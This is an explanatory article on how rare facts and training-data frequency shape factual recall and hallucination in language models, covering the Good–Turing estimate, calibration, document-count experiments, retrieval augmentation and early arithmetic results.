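# Rare Facts, Training-Data Frequency and the Statistical Case for Hallucination in Language Models

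## How models learn facts from text, and how to estimate what a sample has missed

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. In doing so it picks up facts, such as capitals, dates and who wrote which book. It also produces falsehoods that read just like facts, usually called hallucinations. How often a fact appears in the training text affects both, for two reasons that people often confuse. The first is an experimental finding that models recall rarely mentioned facts badly, even though those facts were in the text. The second is a theoretical result about facts that were never in the text. Under certain assumptions a model has to invent some of these, and one can estimate how often by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

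The link between facts seen once and facts never seen comes from a method Alan Turing devised during the Second World War. This section begins with what a language model learns, which helps explain why the method applies.

### Fitting a distribution to text

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a corpus that can now contain trillions of words from web pages, books and code. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a little more probability. The usual score is cross-entropy (lower is better), which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave the correct token.

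Suppose that in a certain context "sandwich" follows "tuna" 70% of the time and "salad" follows it 30% of the time. A model that splits its probability 70/30 has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that puts 99% on "sandwich" has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is large whenever "salad" appears. The true split gives the lowest average loss. Pretraining therefore amounts to fitting a probability distribution, which statisticians call density estimation.

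Training a language model means fitting it to the distribution the text comes from, and the corpus is only a sample from that distribution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model could avoid every error by reciting documents from an error-free corpus. Such a model would still be a poor fit, because it would give zero probability to every sentence outside the corpus, and people write new sentences all the time. A good fit has to reserve some probability for what the corpus left out, and Turing's method estimates how much.

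The same fitted distribution can either predict text or generate it. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole document, so a model can score text that someone else is writing, or write its own by sampling one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the difference with a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named eatery last Tuesday. People write sentences like this often enough that a good predictor should rate them as likely, and a phone keyboard usefully suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model generates such a sentence on its own, the sentence is almost certainly false.

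Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the style of its corpus. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through training on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic graders rate highly. The theory of unavoidable hallucination is about base models, but nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained one.

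### Arbitrary and systematic facts

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The question was closed-book, so the model had to answer from memory, without search or supplied text.

Those dates are hallucinations, which here means plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Researchers do not fully agree on what the term covers. Some apply it to any output without support in the training data or the prompt. Others study models that misreport a document they have been asked to translate or summarise, which is a different problem because the evidence is in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such errors must occur, since a system that can check its output against the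 document can filter them out.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact. A model cannot infer it from other text in the corpus, so if the date itself is missing, the model can only guess. An inequality such as 572 < 120,523 is a systematic fact, which a model can get right without having seen it if it has learned how to compare numbers. Kalai and Vempala confine their argument to arbitrary facts. Models also make arithmetic mistakes, but these must have another cause, such as failure to learn the rule properly, and many people would call them reasoning errors instead of hallucinations.

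The boundary between arbitrary and guessable facts is not sharp. Kalai and Vempala treat what a person had for lunch as arbitrary, but make an exception for people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. The sizes of countries are also hard to classify. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62, on logarithmic scales, between a country's area and the number of times its name appears in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A model that has not learned which of two countries is larger can thus beat chance by naming the one that appears more often in its training data. For such partly guessable facts, a theory that assumes pure arbitrariness will tend to overstate how often a model must be wrong.

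### Calibration

The theory's other main ingredient is calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and the frequencies with which things occur. The statistician Philip Dawid explained the idea in 1982 with a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and colleagues also describe weaker tests. One requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days, and another requires that the two match on days when the forecast was above some threshold.

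A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily a good one. In a town with 100 rainy days a year, someone who announces a 27% chance of rain every morning passes Dawid's test but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster who always knew whether it would rain would also pass. Calibration rules out a consistent gap between stated confidence and results.

Minimising cross-entropy favours calibration. If a model gave some group of outputs too much or too little total probability, rescaling that group's probability would reduce the cross-entropy, so a model that has reached a minimum should have no such error. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 fit this account. On a multiple-choice test, the base model's confidence closely tracked its accuracy, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

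The multiple-choice evidence is suggestive, but choosing among four lettered options does not test the exact property that Kalai and Vempala's theorem uses. In free text, a single fact can be worded in countless ways, and the relevant probability is the one the model gives to the fact itself, summed over all those wordings. Kalai and Vempala concede that this may be intractable to measure.

### The long tail

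Most things that appear in text appear rarely, while a few appear very often. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite of tools for tracing what models know back to their training text, gives counts for a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens whose hyperlinks point to about 4.3 million entities, such as people, places and works. Of these, 993,000 have exactly one link and another 2.2 million have between two and ten, so roughly three-quarters have ten or fewer. Only 13,000, about 0.3%, have more than a thousand.

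Larger corpora also have a long tail. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) finds one in the counts for five types of entity across the complete training corpus of the OLMo 3 models. Even among the names of 215 countries and territories, a few, including the United States and France, appear very often in the OLMo-2 corpus, and the vast majority appear far less often.

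All of these figures count entities, but facts about an entity are rarer than mentions of it. For example, a footballer's name might appear five hundred times in a corpus that includes the player's birthday only once. The distribution of facts therefore presumably has a longer tail than the distribution of names.

The standard mathematical description is a power law, in which the j-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/j^s for some exponent s. In Zipf's law, the best-known case, s is near 1 for words, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. A smaller s means a heavier tail.

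A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton. The share of singletons can be measured among distinct facts or among all observations, and the two shares behave differently as a corpus grows. Take a sample of ten observations that contains five distinct facts, with counts of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Two of the five distinct facts are singletons (40%), but they account for only two of the ten observations (20%). The theory uses the second figure, which is called the singleton rate.

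Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, restate a theorem of Samuel Karlin that covers both figures. If s is above 1 and α = 1/s, the share of distinct items that are singletons approaches α as the number of observations n grows. With s = 2, about half of the distinct items in a large sample will have appeared only once, however large the sample becomes, because new items keep replacing the singletons that turn up again.

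The singleton rate, by contrast, falls in proportion to n^(α−1). With α = 0.5, a corpus a hundred times larger has a singleton rate ten times smaller. With α = 0.9, the same growth lowers the rate by only about 37%, and in the limiting case of α = 1, it falls more slowly than any power of n. Kalai and Vempala remark that under Zipfian and similar laws, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, even as datasets grow. That holds for the share of distinct entities, but the singleton rate still falls with more data, though very slowly when the tail is heavy.

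Karlin's theorem assumes infinitely many possible items. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman explain in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (2007) that new items then never stop appearing, but the number of distinct items grows ever more slowly relative to the sample. With a finite stock of facts, the singletons would eventually run out. Gnedin and colleagues note that the infinite model can still approximate a large finite population, and it has to be treated as an approximation here.

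### The Good–Turing estimate

Turing met the problem while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) retells the story as Turing's colleague I. J. Good told it. Part of the machine's key was a three-letter sequence, which the operator chose from a book that listed every such sequence in random order. The choice was far from random, because someone opening the book was likely to land on an entry that had been used before, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing had a sample of past entries and wanted to know how likely it was that the current, unknown entry was among them. Good published the analysis in 1953, with Turing's permission.

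The missing mass is the probability that the next observation will be one that the sample never contained. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the singleton rate, so for the sample of ten above, the estimated chance that the next observation will be new is 20%. Raw frequencies can't provide this estimate because they leave nothing for the unseen. In that sample they are 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, which already add up to 100%.

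One way to see why this works is to hold out each observation in turn and check whether the remaining nine contain the same fact. They always do for the fact that appears four times and the two facts that appear twice each, which together account for eight of the ten observations. The other two observations are singletons, so two times in ten the held-out fact does not appear in the rest of the sample. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, extends this reading to more general problems.

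The algebra is short. Let p be the probability of a particular fact, and suppose that the n observations are independent draws. The sample misses the fact with probability (1 − p)^n, and when it does, the fact adds p to the missing mass. Summing over all facts gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n.

The fact appears exactly once with probability n·p(1 − p)^(n−1), because its one appearance can fall at any of n positions. Summing over all facts and dividing by n gives

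expected singleton rate = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1).

The two sums differ by a single factor of (1 − p) in each term. For very rare facts, which make up most of the missing mass when the sample is large, that factor is almost 1. The expected singleton rate exceeds the expected missing mass by Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected total probability of the singletons divided by n. The estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/n. With a hundred equally likely facts and a hundred draws, the expected missing mass is 36.6% and the expected singleton rate is 37.0%. The holding-out argument also gives an exact result, that the expected missing mass after n draws equals the expected singleton rate in a sample of n + 1.

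A missing mass of 20% could belong to one fairly common fact that the sample happened to skip or to millions of very rare ones, so the estimate can't be used to count the missing facts. It also applies to the next draw from the same source, and the questions people ask a chatbot may not follow the frequencies of the text it learned from.

### How far off the estimate can be

A developer has only one corpus, so it is not quite enough for the estimate to be accurate on average. McAllester and Schapire gave the first guarantee for a single sample. They proved that, with high probability, the gap between the estimate and the true missing mass shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)/√n, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, gave a simpler proof of a stronger result. Individual facts contribute very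 different amounts to the missing mass, and these contributions are not independent, because a draw that lands on one fact cannot land on another. McAllester and Ortiz showed that, despite this kind of dependence, one can bound the sum of the contributions as if they were independent. The chance that the missing mass differs from its expected value by more than ε is then at most e^(−nε²) in each direction.

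Kalai and Vempala, whose lower bound on hallucination relies on the Good–Turing estimate, combine these results into one formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n observations lies within 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) of the true missing mass. For a million observations and 99% confidence, that is about 0.7 percentage points. For a sample of ten, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the 20% in the worked example illustrates the method but has no guaranteed accuracy.

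The formula is also conservative. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is about 0.61/n. The typical error is therefore at most about 0.78/√n, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point for a million observations. No estimator can bring the worst case below 0.25/n, so a better method could improve on this only slightly.

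These guarantees bound absolute error, so they are of little use when the missing mass is tiny. For example, a margin of 0.7 percentage points is useless if only 0.01% of the probability is missing. However, Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that when frequencies follow a power law, the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass tends to 1 as the sample grows. The method is therefore most reliable on heavy-tailed data such as language.

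Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If fifty websites copy one news story, a fact that would have been a singleton now has a count of fifty, and the estimate drops even though the source holds as many unseen facts as before. Developers reduce this problem by removing many duplicates from their corpora, but the remaining documents are still not independent draws.

Counting singletons also requires deciding when two statements express the same fact, and text is full of near-duplicates. Yi studies a version of the problem where a new observation only has to resemble something seen exactly k times. Even when the groups of similar items overlap, the worst-case mean squared error of the holding-out method is still of order √k/n for k up to half the sample size. The result covers only items seen at least once, so the guarantee does not extend to the missing mass.

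## Trivia questions: accuracy rises with the number of documents that support the answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on whether models can recall facts that are rare in their training data, reported in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the pretraining documents relevant to each trivia question, then checked whether models trained on those documents did better on the questions with more coverage. The models date from 2020 to 2022 and are weak by current standards. Later studies have also found that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents in newer models, but a much-quoted extrapolation from this relationship has held up less well.

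### Counting the documents behind an answer

Because the wording of a fact varies, Kandpal and colleagues searched for pairs of entities instead of fixed sentences. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the pair is Dante Alighieri and the answer, Florence. An entity linker, a program that matches stretches of text to entries in a knowledge base, tags every mention of either one. Documents that mention both count as relevant, and their number is the question's relevant document count. This shortcut relies on earlier work showing that a text that mentions both the subject and the object of a fact often states the fact.

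The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Many questions name several entities, so the researchers kept the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. They dropped any question with a count of zero because they thought a zero probably meant a linking error. The experiment therefore covers facts that are rare in the corpus but not those missing from it.

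To check the counts, the researchers sampled 300 TriviaQA questions and read one document counted as relevant to each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had some related information, such as a page that names the architect of the Chrysler Building but doesn't mention that it was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. The other 40% had no useful information. So a count of ten may include only three or four documents that give the answer. The check could not reveal documents that the linker had missed. Errors like these add noise to the counts, which would usually make a real relationship look weaker.

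Later tools are more precise. The annotations in *LMEnt* also link pronouns and phrases such as "the team" to the right entity, and more than 97% of the passages retrieved using them are correct, even far down the list of results. With plain string search, the share fell as low as 27%.

### Accuracy against document count

The models answered closed-book, after a prompt with four example questions and answers, and only an exact match with an accepted answer counted as correct. The main results come from BLOOM, a family of open models trained on the ROOTS corpus. The largest, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Averaged over that range, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents.

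Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern on Natural Questions and in the GPT-Neo models, whose training corpus is also public. GPT-3 appeared to follow it too, but OpenAI had not released its training data, so the researchers estimated the document counts from a similar public corpus.

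At ten points per tenfold increase, collecting five times as much text would raise accuracy by only about seven points. Switching to a different corpus would not help much either. The researchers ranked the TriviaQA questions by relevant document count in five corpora that different groups built in different ways. The rank correlations between corpora ran from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

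### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Accuracy might rise with the number of supporting documents only because models do better on famous people and places in general. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by counting the documents that mention the question's entity alone, and those that mention the answer alone. Both counts correlated with accuracy across all questions, but neither did among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. Thousands of pages about Florence apparently don't teach a model where Dante was born if they don't mention Dante. However, accuracy is low on all questions with so few shared documents, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

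Kandpal and colleagues also measured human accuracy on Natural Questions, using questions that five annotators had answered. They scored each annotator against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers suggest that questions about rare things tend to be simpler, and that the Wikipedia pages about them are shorter.

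The annotators had the relevant page in front of them, so this control shows only that the rare questions are not confusing or badly written. Without the page, most people would presumably also find obscure facts harder to recall.

### Deleting the documents and retraining

Changing the corpus is a stronger test. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest.

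The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did badly and differed little.

The large loss is good evidence of a causal link. Both models answered the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the loss. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall.

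For questions with few supporting documents, the experiment had little chance of finding an effect, because removing the documents can only slightly lower the accuracy of a model that already gets most of these questions wrong. The result is consistent with the idea that such a model learns almost nothing from a handful of documents, but it does not establish this or show how many more documents the model would have needed.

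The experiment also compares only many documents with none, and not, for example, a thousand with a hundred, so the evidence for the shape of the accuracy curve is still correlational. Deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes a lot of other information about Dante, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. With 100 questions in each range and one training run per corpus, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. Training on invented people avoids most of these problems because the experimenter decides how often each fact appears.

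### A causal estimate without retraining

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the effects of training data without retraining, which takes a lot of compute. They studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. They suspected that such models often fill the blank with whichever answer appears most frequently alongside the subject, regardless of the rest of the sentence. For "Barack Obama was born in [blank]", that answer would be Chicago.

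To test this, the researchers took the answer that appears most often with each subject in the training text and compared it with the next most frequent, using the same sentence for both. They adjusted for how often each pair appeared together. They also included sentences for which the most frequent answer is probably wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of [blank]". They then estimated how much more likely a model is to choose an answer because it is the one that appears most often with the subject.

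For BERT-base, the estimate was 18.5 percentage points. Across 25 copies of BERT trained with different random seeds, it averaged 17.8, with little variation. It was only 5.8 for a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained on the same text, and close to zero for untrained models. The effect also depended on the type of fact: it was almost 58 points for manufacturers and capitals but only about 2 for places of birth, so the Obama example is not typical.

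These estimates are valid only if the researchers measured everything that influences both co-occurrence and the model's answer. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption "strong and untestable".

Their result makes it less clear that a high document count helps. A model that picks the word that appears most often with the subject will score well on trivia, where that word is often correct, and fail when it isn't. In one of their examples, a model completed both "Paris, the capital of [blank]" and "Paris is not the capital of [blank]" with "France". Accuracy on ordinary trivia questions therefore doesn't show whether a model knows the fact or is only picking the most frequent word.

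### Wikipedia page views as a cheaper measure

At about the same time as Kandpal's team, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar pattern using monthly views of the Wikipedia page about the question's subject instead of document counts. This measure works for models whose training data is secret, and it depends only on the question, so a system can check it before trying to answer.

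PopQA is a set of about 14,000 questions made by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a public database. The questions cover 16 types of fact, and many concern obscure subjects. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly. For almost every type of fact, the ten models tested did better on questions about popular subjects. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was stronger in larger models, at roughly 0.4 for the best GPT-3 version and 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo.

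The exceptions were mostly facts that a model can guess, so some correct answers about rare subjects do not come from memory. Accuracy on "In what country is…?" was high at every level of popularity, probably because the subject's name is often a clue. Models tended to answer "red" to questions about colours.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much model size helps with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were much better at them. But on the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, Mallen and colleagues found accuracies of 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion, and 19% for GPT-3. They suspected that earlier studies had used questions about fairly popular subjects, and later evidence on model size supports them.

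### The quintillion-parameter extrapolation

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 (one quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained for the task. They give a lower figure, one quadrillion (10^15), in the paper's introduction, and they note in the appendix that the required size varies with the models and questions.

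The uncertainty is wider than that range, because the BLOOM models span about 2.5 orders of magnitude in size and the projection extends almost seven more beyond the largest. If the line were twice as steep, the projected size would fall from 10^18 to about 4 × 10^14 parameters. The target is also demanding, because the human annotators could read the relevant page, while the model had to rely on memory.

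A straight line is probably also the wrong shape. Accuracy can't go above 100%, and for questions of similar difficulty it usually follows an S-curve as models grow, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near the top. A line fitted to the slow start will greatly overestimate the model size needed.

The best test so far comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). Li ran a benchmark of 1,400 questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Averaged over the tiers, accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in size, and size alone explained 91% of the variation. The logarithmic relationship that Kandpal's team saw in BLOOM thus extends to much larger models from many developers.

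A tenfold increase in model size added 30 points in the fourth tier, but only 8 in the sixth and 2 in the seventh. This difference between tiers probably resolves the disagreement between Kandpal's team and Mallen's. Natural Questions mostly asks about popular subjects, so even its rarer items were within reach of larger models in 2022. The most obscure questions in PopQA were still in the range where added size made little difference.

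Today's best models get far more of these facts right. GPT-5.5 scored 83% overall and 67% on the sixth tier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models, scored 16.5% on that tier when answering directly and 46% when it reasoned first. This suggests that a model can store a fact but fail to recall it without reasoning first. On the seventh tier, the best scores were between 22% and 28%, and Li attributes these scores partly to lucky guesses.

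OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.5. Li estimates that it has about 5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The estimate is based on the model's accuracy, so it isn't independent evidence of how accuracy depends on size. Even so, a quintillion is more than 60,000 times the top of that range.

The comparison with Kandpal's forecast is indirect because Li used different questions and sorted them mainly by which of six reference models could answer them, not by counting documents. The sixth tier, for example, consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and Kimi K2.5 did not. The results therefore don't show how GPT-5.5 would do on Kandpal's rare questions. Still, it now seems very unlikely that models need anywhere near 10^18 parameters to answer most questions of that kind. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) provides similar evidence. It reports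 that leading models increasingly agree on the answers to common factual questions, so its benchmark uses obscure facts to distinguish them.

Kandpal's broader point about scale has held up better. Each further gain still requires multiplying the size of the model, and better training methods do not seem to have changed this. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear sign that newer models store more facts than older ones of the same size.

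Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combine size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check whether the references were real. The formula for the average quality of a model's references on a topic is

quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the data. Across 16 models with known sizes, the formula explained 60% of the variation.

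In the steep part of the curve, a tenfold increase in size raised the quality of the Llama models' references by about 0.22. A tenfold increase in publications on the topic raised reference quality by about 0.08 across all the model families. Very roughly, a model ten times larger could do as well as the smaller one on a topic with several hundred times fewer publications. But the number of publications is only a proxy for what was in the training data, and a topic with more papers also has more facts to learn.

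### Newer models with open corpora

Researchers can now repeat the original experiment on models whose developers have released all the training text. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) used nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. For each question, the researchers retrieved 100 candidate pages, kept those that contained the answer, and had another language model check that the surrounding passage answered the question. This check removed about a tenth of the questions that had seemed to have support in the corpus.

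Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than fifty supporting documents as on questions with one to five. This did not hold for the smallest models, with 561 million parameters, because they could answer almost none of the questions.

Gu and colleagues also kept the questions for which they found no supporting document, which Kandpal's team had dropped. On Natural Questions, a model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 0.8% of these correctly, compared with 19.6% of the questions with support. On SQuAD, a second set of questions, the figures were 1.5% and 11.4%. So a small model often fails even on facts that its corpus contains. These figures don't show how many of the failures were hallucinations, since declining to answer also counts as a failure.

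In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training. They tested it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The correlation between the logarithm of that count and the probability of a correct answer was weak after 41 billion tokens of training, 0.95 after 125 billion, and 0.93 at the end.

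They also tried to use the document count alone to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. In English, the best rule was to predict a correct answer whenever at least 108 documents supported the fact, and this was right 82% of the time. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done nearly as well. The count is evidently much better for predicting average accuracy than individual answers.

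Some facts were exceptions to the pattern. The model could recall them in languages where they were rare, such as Catalan, because they were common in English. Liu and colleagues found that this transfer was limited and occurred mainly for facts involving names.

Small models are much more accurate on common facts than on rare ones. *LMEnt* reports that OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, correctly answered 74% of the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appeared together in a Wikipedia corpus, but only 14% of PopQA overall. OLMo-1B, an older model of similar size, scored 66% and 10%.

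There is some evidence that models represent facts differently once they are common enough in the training data. For some types of fact, a linear formula can convert the model's internal representation of a subject, such as a country, into that of the answer, such as its capital. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) looked for such formulas in OLMo and GPT-J, and found them much more often for types of fact whose subjects and answers often appeared together in the training data. Once the average number of these joint appearances passed a threshold, a good formula was very likely to exist, even early in training.

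### What a document count leaves out

Two facts can have the same count and still differ in how easy they are to learn. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) gives the example of company headquarters. Models recall Nvidia's more easily than Apple's because "Apple" appears in so many other contexts. The researchers trained three models of their own, with up to 13 billion parameters, and tested these and a fourth on 12,468 facts. They replaced the raw count with

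I(s, o) = P(s, o) · log [P(s, o) / (P(s)·P(o))],

where P(s, o) is the share of paragraphs that contain both the subject and the answer, and P(s) and P(o) are the shares that contain each one. The score is higher when the two appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Co-occurrence alone explained 68% to 75% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. This score, adjusted for model size, explained 84% to 86%.

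Names have a similar effect. Among computer scientists with similar citation counts, Li found that models recognised 45% of those with distinctive names but only 23% of those with common East Asian surnames. Other differences between the two groups may explain some of this gap.

A subject's popularity is an even rougher guide, because its name appears far more often than most facts about it. For prominent entities, Li's models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, both figures were below 30%. Models also gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of the founding-year questions, but to under 1% of the questions about capitals. Any four-digit number looks plausible as a year, so a model can easily make one up.

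*Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped 600 entities by the number of Wikidata statements about them and tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. The effect of popularity differed among the three models.

### Giving the model the text

In retrieval augmentation, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't need to remember the fact. Kandpal and colleagues first tried an ideal version, in which GPT-Neo models received the 300 words of Wikipedia around the correct answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions. The models now did better on rare questions than on common ones, as the human annotators had, which is further evidence that the rare questions were not harder in themselves.

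In practice, a system has to find the right passage first. The researchers used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the models the top three paragraphs. This improved accuracy regardless of how many documents supported the answer, and it helped most on questions about rare facts. BM25 was slightly worse at finding passages for rare facts, so some of the accuracy gap remained.

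Retrieval can also make answers worse. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top paragraph found by a search system called Contriever for each PopQA question. This corrected a wrong answer on 17% of questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%. When it did harm, the paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall. Retrieval helped mostly on questions about unpopular subjects, and on popular ones the model often did as well or better without it.

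They therefore built a system that searches only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of fact. The system reached 46.5% accuracy on PopQA when combined with a method that has GPT-3 write its own background passage, about five points more than any system that treated all questions alike. On the least popular questions, even a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 when only GPT-Neo had search.

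Experiments with nanochat gave similar results. When Gu and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the accuracy of a 1.9-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions rose from 20% to 47%. Accuracy then depended less on the number of supporting documents in the corpus, but still depended on it somewhat. The models also used a supplied passage more successfully when their training text had contained the answer, although those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Irrelevant passages lowered accuracy even on questions whose answers were in the corpus, and adding more of them lowered it further.

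## Arithmetic: early models did better on common numbers

Arithmetic is systematic, so the theorems on unavoidable hallucination don't cover it. A model that has learned to multiply can work out 23 × 18 without having seen the answer, but the open models of the early 2020s fell well short of this. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that these models multiplied far more accurately when the numbers were common in their training text.

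Common numbers also tend to be easier to calculate with, so the result does not by itself show that frequency caused the better performance. Later experiments separated frequency from difficulty more carefully and found that frequency does affect performance on some rule-governed tasks, though much less in a model trained to reason.

### The 2022 experiment

Razeghi's team tested GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. The research group EleutherAI had trained all three on the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text. Because the Pile is public, the team could count how often each number appears in it, and how often two or three terms appear within five words of each other.

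They wrote questions for eleven tasks. Two were plain addition and multiplication, with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 questions each. Two more replaced the plus or times sign with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from examples. The other seven were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes. Each prompt contained 0 to 16 solved examples, and they averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

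The experiment compares common numbers with very common ones. Even the least common numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, whereas the hard trivia questions in Kandpal's study had around ten relevant documents.

The main measure is the performance gap, which is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. For multiplication there are about 100 first numbers, so each tenth contains ten of them. Each is multiplied by 50 others under five sets of examples, giving about 2,500 answers per tenth. If a model got 2,000 right for the ten most common numbers (80%) and 250 right for the ten least common (10%), the gap would be 70 percentage points.

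The researchers also ranked questions by how often the first number appears near the correct answer, such as 23 near 414. The table gives GPT-J's results with two examples in the prompt. For the time conversions, the first gap is based on how often the number appears near its unit, and the second on how often the number, its unit and the answer appear near each other.

| Task | Accuracy | Gap without the answer | Gap with the answer |
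|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |
| Years to months | 21.8% | 58.0 points | 53.0 points |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 points | 43.1 points |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right when the first number was among the ten most common, and at most 22.4% when it was among the ten least common. The gap was much smaller for addition.

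Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero. With two examples, GPT-J was still much more accurate on common numbers, but with four its accuracy rose to 96.7% and the first gap fell to 2.9 points. With eight, the gap was zero. No other task came close to these results. Even with 16 examples, GPT-J converted years to months correctly only 56.7% of the time, with a gap of 58.7 points.

The conversion results are noisy because each task has at most 100 questions, so a tenth of them is ten or fewer. For instance, the gap for converting weeks to days dropped from 70.6 points with eight examples to 22.1 with sixteen, although accuracy hardly changed.

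### Does a gap show that the model had not learned the rule?

Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well whether the numbers in the question are common or rare. A large gap in accuracy would suggest that the model relies on patterns remembered from its training text. They recommended checking a model's results against its pretraining corpus before claiming that it can reason. They also accepted that finding no gap would not be enough to prove reasoning.

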